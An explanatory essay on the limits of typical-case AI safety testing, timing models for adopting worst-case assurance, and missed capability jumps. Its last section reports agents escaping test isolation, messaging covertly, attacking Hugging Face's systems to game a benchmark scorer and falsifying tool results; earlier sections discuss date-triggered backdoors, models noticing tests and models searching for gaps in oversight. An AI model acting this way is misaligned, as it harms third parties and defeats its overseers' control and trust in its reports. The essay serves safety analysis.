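# Adopting Worst-Case AI Alignment Assurance Too Late

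## What typical-case and worst-case assurance mean

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers mostly judge alignment by watching how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Many researchers expect that this will not be enough once models can do very serious damage. They say developers will then need worst-case assurance, which is an argument, backed by evidence or proof, that a model will not cause a catastrophe even under rare or hostile conditions. Much of the research behind such assurance is unfinished, so developers who turn to it only after their models become dangerous will run those models for some time while relying on evidence suited to weaker ones.

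A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another model score its responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September 2026, describes also using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before it answers. Because developers don't write the model's behaviour as a list of rules, they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

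OpenAI tested Astra with difficult prompts based on real conversations, "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and automated attackers that adjust to the model's replies. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic combines reports from pilot users, monitoring of use inside the company, a review of training data and an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the audit method, describes 2,300 sessions built from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one model probes the target and another scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. The result of such testing is usually a comparison between models. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour.

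These are typical-case methods, which align or check a model using evidence from the conditions in which developers trained and tested it. The automated attackers go somewhat beyond ordinary use, but their evidence still comes only from cases that somebody tried. Worst-case assurance has to cover every condition in a stated set, including conditions that nobody tried, so it needs something beyond test results, such as a formal proof or an understanding of the model's internal computations. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative for a safety claim than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

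### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible failure rate, statisticians set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p, a derivation that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for small clinical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the answer is about 3/n, and the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" when a side effect never appears in a trial, because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns, the drug may still cause it.

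In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the bound to published safety tests. Passing all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, shows at best that a model's harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that did harm once in every thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing. Typical-case testing is still useful, because passing the same test is strong evidence against common failures. If the rate in question is one in a hundred, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would.

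Testing can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a billion uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 million tests, which is far more than developers normally run. At a billion uses a day, it would happen about once a day. That volume is realistic, since United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Even if all 100 million tests are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in 100 million, or 30 failures a day at a billion daily uses. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

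A rude reply once a day is a nuisance, but giving someone usable help with a biological weapon once a day is far more serious. The tests are furthest from adequate for failures of this more serious kind.

Developers can get more evidence from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grew regularly with the number of prompts, which let them extrapolate. Forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. A skilled attacker can also provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In an illustrative case from Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed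 campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no bad output, when the harm being tested for occurs once in a thousand. A developer must know both success rates to use this figure, but hardly any report even the rate against a model known to be unsafe.

### When the bound no longer holds

The 3/n bound rests on assumptions that real tests often break, including that the prompts are independent. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, as variations on a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a test set provides only as much evidence as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones.

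A more serious assumption is that real use resembles the test. A clean result limits the failure rate only on the kind of input that the developer sampled. All of a model's failures could occur on inputs that the test almost never included but that users send constantly. Kaur compared two leading benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely than ordinary queries do, but Kaur had no large collection of attacks to check. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limit, since they assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

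This is also why a failure too rare to find can still deserve attention. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that checks, with every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. Until it is, the model behaves exactly as its developers want, and then it does something completely different. The probability of failure is tiny under today's conditions but jumps on 1 January 2032. Testers could try to fake the date with invented news stories, but a capable model may notice that the stories don't fit together. In an extreme version based on cryptography, the trigger is an input that no feasible search can find, though anyone who already has it can use it.

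Hilton's model could look for signs of a test instead of a date. Real models already raise the possibility that they are being tested. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Astra did so in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were therefore not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI also cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

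None of this shows that Astra behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it, but it does affect how much a developer can learn from a test with no failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. If the cases were independent and typical of real work, 50 without a failure would put Astra's rate below about 6%, and 5,000 would put it below 0.06%. But if a model behaves in one particular way whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one inference, and the developer may learn little more from 5,000 clean cases than from one.

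### Reasons for assuming the worst

Alignment researchers often reason as if anything that can go wrong will. They do so for several reasons, which are easy to confuse with one another, and most of which have little to do with how capable a model is.

The reason for worst-case assurance that bears most directly on capability is that something may be searching for flaws. Reviewers who catch 99 harmful plans in 100 do well if the plans reach them at random, but they achieve very little if the system proposing the plans can work out which one they will miss. The rarity of a failure doesn't protect against a system that steers towards it. People who write jailbreaks already search for flaws in models of every capability level. A more capable model could also search for flaws in its own oversight, which a weak model cannot do because it does not understand its overseers well enough to plan around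 them.

A different worry is that most of the high-scoring models a training process could produce may be misaligned. Training does not optimize for misalignment, so the risk depends on how common misaligned models are among the possible results. If half were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Capability matters here only indirectly, because a model has to be fairly capable before training could lead it to the strategy "behave well until the tests are over".

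Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe one always exists. They do this because a scheme that survives the eavesdropper will also work in easier conditions, and because the assumption is simple and convenient to reason with. Some alignment researchers make pessimistic assumptions in the same way, as a choice of method that would be equally sensible for a weak model.

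Other researchers concentrate on bad scenarios because their work could make the most difference there. They may think alignment will probably be easy but still prepare for the hard case, because their work would add little in the easy one. Choosing to spend effort this way is not evidence that the hard case is likely.

Some mishap may also be likely even when each particular one, such as a saboteur among the people who label training data, is improbable. If a hundred independent mishaps each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. This argument applies to any complicated project, as does the common observation that plans tend to be too optimistic. However, more capable models with access to more systems probably have more ways to go wrong and do more harm when they do.

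Only the argument that a model may search for failures, as an opponent would, gives a clear reason to require a different kind of evidence as models improve. The objection that a failure is very unlikely is also weakest against this argument. A sceptic would have to show that the model is not searching for such failures, or that there are none it could find.

### Aviation's target and the case for switching

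Engineers in other fields estimate the probability of very rare disasters. Commercial aviation aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Manufacturers can't show this through test flights, because by the rule of three they would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the measured failure rates of components and an analysis of how those failures combine.

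Alignment has no such parts list. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the records needed to compute base rates, its failure modes are not well defined, and the systems and their surroundings keep changing. A claim that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore lack comparable evidence. Navaie does take from aviation the principle that evidence should become more stringent as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

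That principle is the main reason many researchers propose changing standards as capability rises. While models are weak, typical-case methods are reasonable because they take little effort, and the developer can usually repair the damage from a missed failure and learn from it. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a study of how to find rare behaviours, observes that the consequences of such behaviours become more serious as models improve. If a failure does a thousand times as much damage, it must be a thousand times as rare to keep the expected harm the same, and showing that takes a thousand times as many tests without a failure. At some point developers cannot run that many tests, and a model that can recognise a test may make the results uninformative before then. Not everyone concludes that developers must abandon trial and error at that point; the plan known as "bumpers" would keep using it.

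Worst-case assurance would not eliminate the risk. In machine learning, a guarantee over every conceivable input is usually unattainable, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can give complete assurance for a general-purpose system. This is why the definition refers to a "stated set". A developer might show that a model cannot send data out of a sealed computer system, whatever anyone types into it. That guarantee would be very valuable, but it would not cover the case where the model persuades an employee to carry the data out.

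## The timing condition for a switch that comes too late

A developer that relies on typical-case methods now and plans to move to worst-case assurance later needs a signal for when to move. The usual signal is a capability threshold. The developer tests its models for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and tightens its standards when a model shows them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this plan assumes a long enough gap between the precursor and dangerous capabilities for testers to catch the precursor and halt development. A simple timing model gives the minimum length of this gap.

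### Deriving the slack

Suppose a single number describes capability, it doubles every d months, and models become dangerous when it reaches D. The developer starts work on worst-case assurance when measured capability reaches a fraction b of D. If the tests measure capability perfectly, it must then double log2(1/b) more times to reach D, so the developer has d·log2(1/b) months of warning. For example, a trigger at a quarter of D leaves two doublings, or 2d months.

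Tests often understate what a model can do, since testers rarely bring out its best performance. If true capability is g times the measured figure, it is already g·b·D when the trigger fires, and the warning time is d·log2(g) months shorter.

Several delays then use up the rest. If tests are Δ months apart, a model may cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next (on average the wait is half of Δ, but a careful planner allows for all of it). The developer takes a further a months to interpret the result and decide to act. The method itself has a lead time of L months, from the start of work to reliable use. What remains is the slack:

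slack = d·log2(1/b) − d·log2(g) − Δ − a − L

If the slack is negative, the switch is late, and the developer has dangerous models without the stricter assurance for that number of months.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Capability doubles every 5 months and the trigger is a quarter of the dangerous level, which gives 10 months of warning. True capability is twice the measured figure, which removes 5 of those months. Tests are 3 months apart, a decision takes 1 month and the method takes 36. The slack is 10 − 5 − 3 − 1 − 36 = −35 months, so the assurance arrives almost three years after capability reaches the dangerous level.

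Lowering the trigger adds surprisingly little warning. Each halving of the trigger level b adds one doubling time, here 5 months, however low the trigger already is. Breaking even takes 45 months of warning, or nine doublings, so the trigger would have to be set at 1/512 of the dangerous level. A model at that level would probably look harmless, so a developer that started work then would in effect be starting on a planned date, long before any test result gave it a reason to.

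The same trigger works much better if the method already exists. Without L, the example has 1 month to spare if the trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, and 11 months if it is set at a sixteenth. A capability trigger can therefore work for installing a finished method, but hardly for starting years of research, which has to begin for some other reason, such as a forecast.

### Four ways to be late

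A developer may not notice the crossing because its tests underestimate the model's capabilities or are run too rarely. In the example, this causes an 8-month delay.

The company may see the crossing and not act, which lengthens a. One month is an optimistic value for a when a company has a launch date. If managers argue for a year over an ambiguous result, the slack falls by nearly another year.

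It may act promptly but have no method ready. This accounts for the 36 months, by far the largest part of the delay. Even with perfect tests and an instant decision, the switch would come 26 months late. Testing every month instead of every three months would gain only 2 months, while starting the research a year earlier would gain 12.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the developer has a method it cannot apply to its existing models. If a method has to shape training from the beginning, the developer must train a replacement, and people may keep using the old model in the meantime. The slack could be positive for the developer's next model while every model it has already released remains without assurance.

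### The current doubling time

The best-known measurement that could stand in for d comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, not to how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

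The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

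The table reruns the example with each doubling time and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Doubling time | Slack with a finished method | Slack with 36 months of research | Trigger needed to break even with 36 months of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR, 2019–2025) | +2.5 months | −33.5 months | about 1/150 |
| 5 months (illustrative) | +1 month | −35 months | 1/512 |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | +0.3 months | −35.7 months | about 1/1,300 |
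| 3.6 months (latest, from Faisal) | −0.4 months | −36.4 months | about 1/4,400 |
| 2.9 months (METR, since 2024) | −1.1 months | −37.1 months | about 1/27,000 |

The lateness hardly changes, because the 36 months of research outweigh everything else, but the break-even trigger changes greatly. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a finished method that took no time to install would arrive about twelve days late.

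Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person four working weeks, though nobody has established such a level. A quarter of that is one working week, which is about Astra's current horizon. The break-even trigger, at 1/4,400 of the level, is a task of about two minutes. METR puts the horizon of the first GPT-4, from 2023, at three and a half minutes, which is already past the trigger. Doublings took longer in those years, so the real deadline for starting would have been somewhat later than the formula implies, but it would still have passed long ago.

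The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shift that large changes the warning time by more than four months. Estimates for individual models can be even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the latest pace, whereas a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level gives only about 7 months of warning before any deductions. METR has since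 added longer tasks, which should help, though people's times on such tasks are hard to measure. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A sceptic could also say that METR's whole scale overstates what models can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the task lengths that companies report from their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than forecast.

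If the dangerous activities resemble messy real work, measured capability may overstate the true level, which makes g less than 1. Setting g to 1/33 adds about 18 months of warning at the latest doubling time. With the example's other numbers, the switch is then about 15 months late instead of more than 36, and it would be on time if capability took at least 5.7 months to double. Naam's objection therefore reduces the delay considerably, but a three-year research project would finish in time only if real-world progress is also slower than METR's trend.

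### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a similar timing problem. A large enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption now in use. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organisation will replace its encryption in time. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the number of years it needs to move to new encryption, and Z the number of years until such a computer exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, the organisation is late. X matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when the computer arrives. An organisation whose records must stay secret for ten years and whose migration takes five is already late if the computer is twelve years away.

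Y corresponds to L, and Z corresponds to the time left before models become dangerous. Both conditions are useful because a planner can compare rough durations without knowing an exact date.

The analogy fails for Y, which covers different work in each case. The US standards institute NIST finalised its post-quantum standards in 2024, as the security firm Encryption Consulting notes, so Y in cryptography is mostly the time it takes to install something that exists. For AI, Y also includes much of the research behind worst-case assurance, which has yet to be done. Cryptographers also know which schemes a quantum computer would break, whereas nobody can say with confidence what level of AI capability is dangerous. A bank cannot slow down the building of quantum computers, but AI developers are better placed because they build the dangerous systems themselves and could choose to build them more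 slowly. X has no exact counterpart in AI, though a model that outsiders have copied is somewhat like a recorded message, since later precautions do not affect it.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats L as known, but nobody knows in advance how long research will take or whether it will succeed. A developer that sets its trigger to break even on a median estimate of L will be late about half the time. The goal can also become outdated during the work. In mid-2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a programme, running until the end of 2027, to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. By May 2026, according to its director Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, AI had progressed faster than the plan expected and timely international agreement looked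 less likely. The agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for formal verification, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

The doubling time may not be constant either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

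If the acceleration feeds on itself, there is much less time. Suppose the next doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. All future doublings together then take 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 months, so a 36-month project would finish too late however high the dangerous level was. Real growth would hit some limit, but perhaps not soon enough to help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that the acceleration will compound, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive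 in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A 36-month project that began in December 2026 would not end until December 2029.

Faster AI could also speed up safety research. Suppose it makes safety and capability research k times as fast, so that both L and d shrink by that factor. With k = 2, the example's slack becomes (5 − 36)/2 − 4 = −19.5 months. The delay is shorter, but no value of k makes the slack positive, because the research already took longer than the available warning. If the doubling time stayed at 5 months, L would have to fall from 36 months to 1 for the slack to reach zero. A plan to start late and let AI do the research therefore requires AI to speed up safety work far more than capabilities. Extra labour alone may not be enough, since experiments also need computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of capability progress takes roughly a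 tenfold increase in effective research labour.

Assuming a single dangerous level is another simplification. Hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research each have their own D, and probably their own d, so a developer has a separate slack for each and can switch in time for one but too late for another. The danger from each also rises gradually, so a slack of −2 months does not guarantee disaster, nor does +2 months guarantee safety. Barnett and Thiergart raise a more awkward possibility, that a precursor and the dangerous ability may share a cause and appear together. The warning time would then be zero, whatever trigger the developer had chosen.

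Growth is also less smooth than the formula assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes nearly four doublings, so a developer that expected each doubling to take 5 months would expect almost 20 months of warning but might get much less.

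Capability also rises in steps, with each new release. The measured horizon went from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In the worked example, a model just below the trigger has almost half the dangerous level of capability. If the next release slightly more than doubled that capability, it would be dangerous before any test had set off the trigger.

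## Capability jumps that tests miss

Developers test a model's capabilities only at certain points, usually near the end of training or shortly before a release. Between tests, further reinforcement learning may make the model much more capable without making it larger, and staff may already be using it inside the company. Each result applies to one version of the model used in one way, and it may be out of date by the time managers read it.

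Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Outsiders tested both that version and an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the checkpoint was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was much better. Some people who argued that Mythos was no great advance were relying on results for the checkpoint.

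The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance could explain much of that difference, but the April version is also well ahead on Epoch's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks.

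### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities really appear suddenly. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei at Google called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply.

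The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If an answer is marked only right or wrong, it earns no credit unless every digit is correct. When they measured how close each answer came to the correct one, the same family of models improved smoothly.

If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. On a 32-step attack, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 3% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable succeeds 52% of the time. Raising per-step reliability from 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to double the success rate from 30% to 60%. A tester who gave the 90% model ten attempts would see no successes about 71% of the time, and could easily conclude that it lacked the ability.

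Schaeffer's argument is more useful for forecasting than for judging danger. An attack that fails at step 20 may do little damage, so the network's owner often cares most about the all-or-nothing score. But a tester who also records how many steps the model completed can see progress toward a full attack before one succeeds.

Later work found some jumps that scoring does not explain. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by their size. On some tasks, even under smooth metrics, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the jump appear in smaller models than it would have without fine-tuning. This let them predict the jump, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.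 So testers can predict some jumps if they already know which task to examine.

### The hardest cyber range

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. AISI gave it stronger security controls and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it.

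OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is therefore poor evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a defended company. But the missing safeguards do not explain the difference between the models, because AISI disabled them for Sol too.

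A jump from no successes to all successes also exaggerates how much the underlying ability changed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges of varying difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Sol was already a fairly capable attacker, but a developer looking only at Zero Energy would not have known that.

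The change still took OpenAI to a different level of its safety framework. The company had rated Sol and earlier models "High" for hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical", the level at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A developer that waited to prepare until it had a model just below Critical might never have had such a model to test.

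### The precursor assumption

A trigger based on a precursor capability works only if the precursor appears before the dangerous capability and leaves enough time to act. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, trace this idea through the companies' safety policies. Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed a buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on one implicitly. Barnett and Thiergart describe the risk that both abilities arrive together, and the risk that the buffer is so narrow that a model gains both between two scheduled tests.

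A dangerous ability may not require a precursor at all. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with complicated hidden back doors. But they argue that nobody can currently prove such an order for dangerous abilities in general, because researchers understand too little about how abilities arise. A model might also reach a dangerous ability by a route no human would take, without the skills that testers thought it needed. A better way of using an existing model could also improve the precursor and the dangerous ability at once, with no new training.

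Discovering a capability jump late matters less for misuse than for misalignment. If a developer discovers after training that a model would be useful to criminals, it can still withhold the model, as long as nobody steals it first. A misaligned model could do harm while the developer is training it or using it internally, so a test just before release may be too late.

Barnett and Thiergart show that the assumption is unproven, but they don't show that precursors usually fail. In AISI's tests, the easier ability did come first. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones by April, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which went on to complete the harder range, Zero Energy. This gave about five months of warning, roughly as long as AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

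### How gaps in testing delay detection

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how late testers might notice that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. It puts all dangers on a single scale, y, where y_t is the system's true level at time t and y* is the threshold. Each test looks for danger at a particular level, and r(y) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level y. This rate is high where testers have many good tests. The testers' estimate of the system's danger, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects.

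A test for a level above y_t always comes back negative, because the system has not reached that level. Only tests between y* and y_t can therefore reveal that it has crossed the threshold. In a very short stretch of the scale, of length dy, the probability of detecting something is r(y)·dy. Multiplying together the probabilities of detecting nothing in each stretch gives the probability that testers have missed the crossing:

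P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If the detection rate is a constant k, the probability that tests miss the crossing is exp(−k(y_t − y*)). Immediately after the crossing, this probability is close to 1, however good the tests are, and it falls as the system becomes more dangerous. For a 95% chance of detection, the system must be about 3/k past the threshold, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. The estimate ŷ is also lower than the true level, and the average gap approaches 1/k as the system moves further past the threshold.

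In the illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. They compare two test suites, one with four times the detection rate of the other (rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce their results). When the suites detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the better one does so after an average of 0.5 steps and the weaker one after 1.5. If each step were a doubling of capability at the latest pace of one every 3.6 months, the weaker suite would detect the crossing more than five months late on average. The weaker suite also misses the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases.

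Bova and colleagues then reduced the detection rate above level 6 to 0.1, as though testers had no money to develop harder tests. The better suite missed the crossing in about 10% of cases and the weaker one in 40%. When they also moved the threshold above level 6, both suites missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues concluded that inferring real detection rates from published evaluations would be difficult. Their model also has no false alarms and reduces every kind of danger to one scale. It is more useful for deciding which capability levels to test. Testers who concentrate on levels just above today's models may have no suitable tests when capability jumps, but those who concentrate on the threshold may see little until models reach it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between the two.

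Hacking benchmarks had a similar gap in early 2026. Models already scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI could see the large difference between the two models only once harder benchmarks became available. One was ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws for which a model must develop a working attack.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

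A benchmark such as ExploitGym scores each agent (a copy of a model working on its own with software tools) on a separate task. It doesn't measure what hundreds of agents could do together, so testers can know every individual score and still miss an ability of the group.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how that isolation failed. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through shared internal software, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

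The trouble often began with impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined it to help the others. METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message system before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, always on a small scale.

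METR concluded that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. It was less sure how much coordination helped overall. The agents sometimes got in one another's way, and during the period METR studied, they never found a general method of fooling the scorer.

An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. According to OpenAI, it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its training emphasised persistence and working with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. A rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered this model, and a rule based on size would have treated it much like Sol.

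The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert the day before.

But staff had seen earlier signs. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in mid-May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) also reports that staff took weeks to notice. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a more serious breach of the shared software in early July, OpenAI took that installation offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before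 the agents set up the message system they used in the attack. Incident-response leaders had not yet understood how significant the messages were. Better detection alone might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had already detected parts of the problem and continued.

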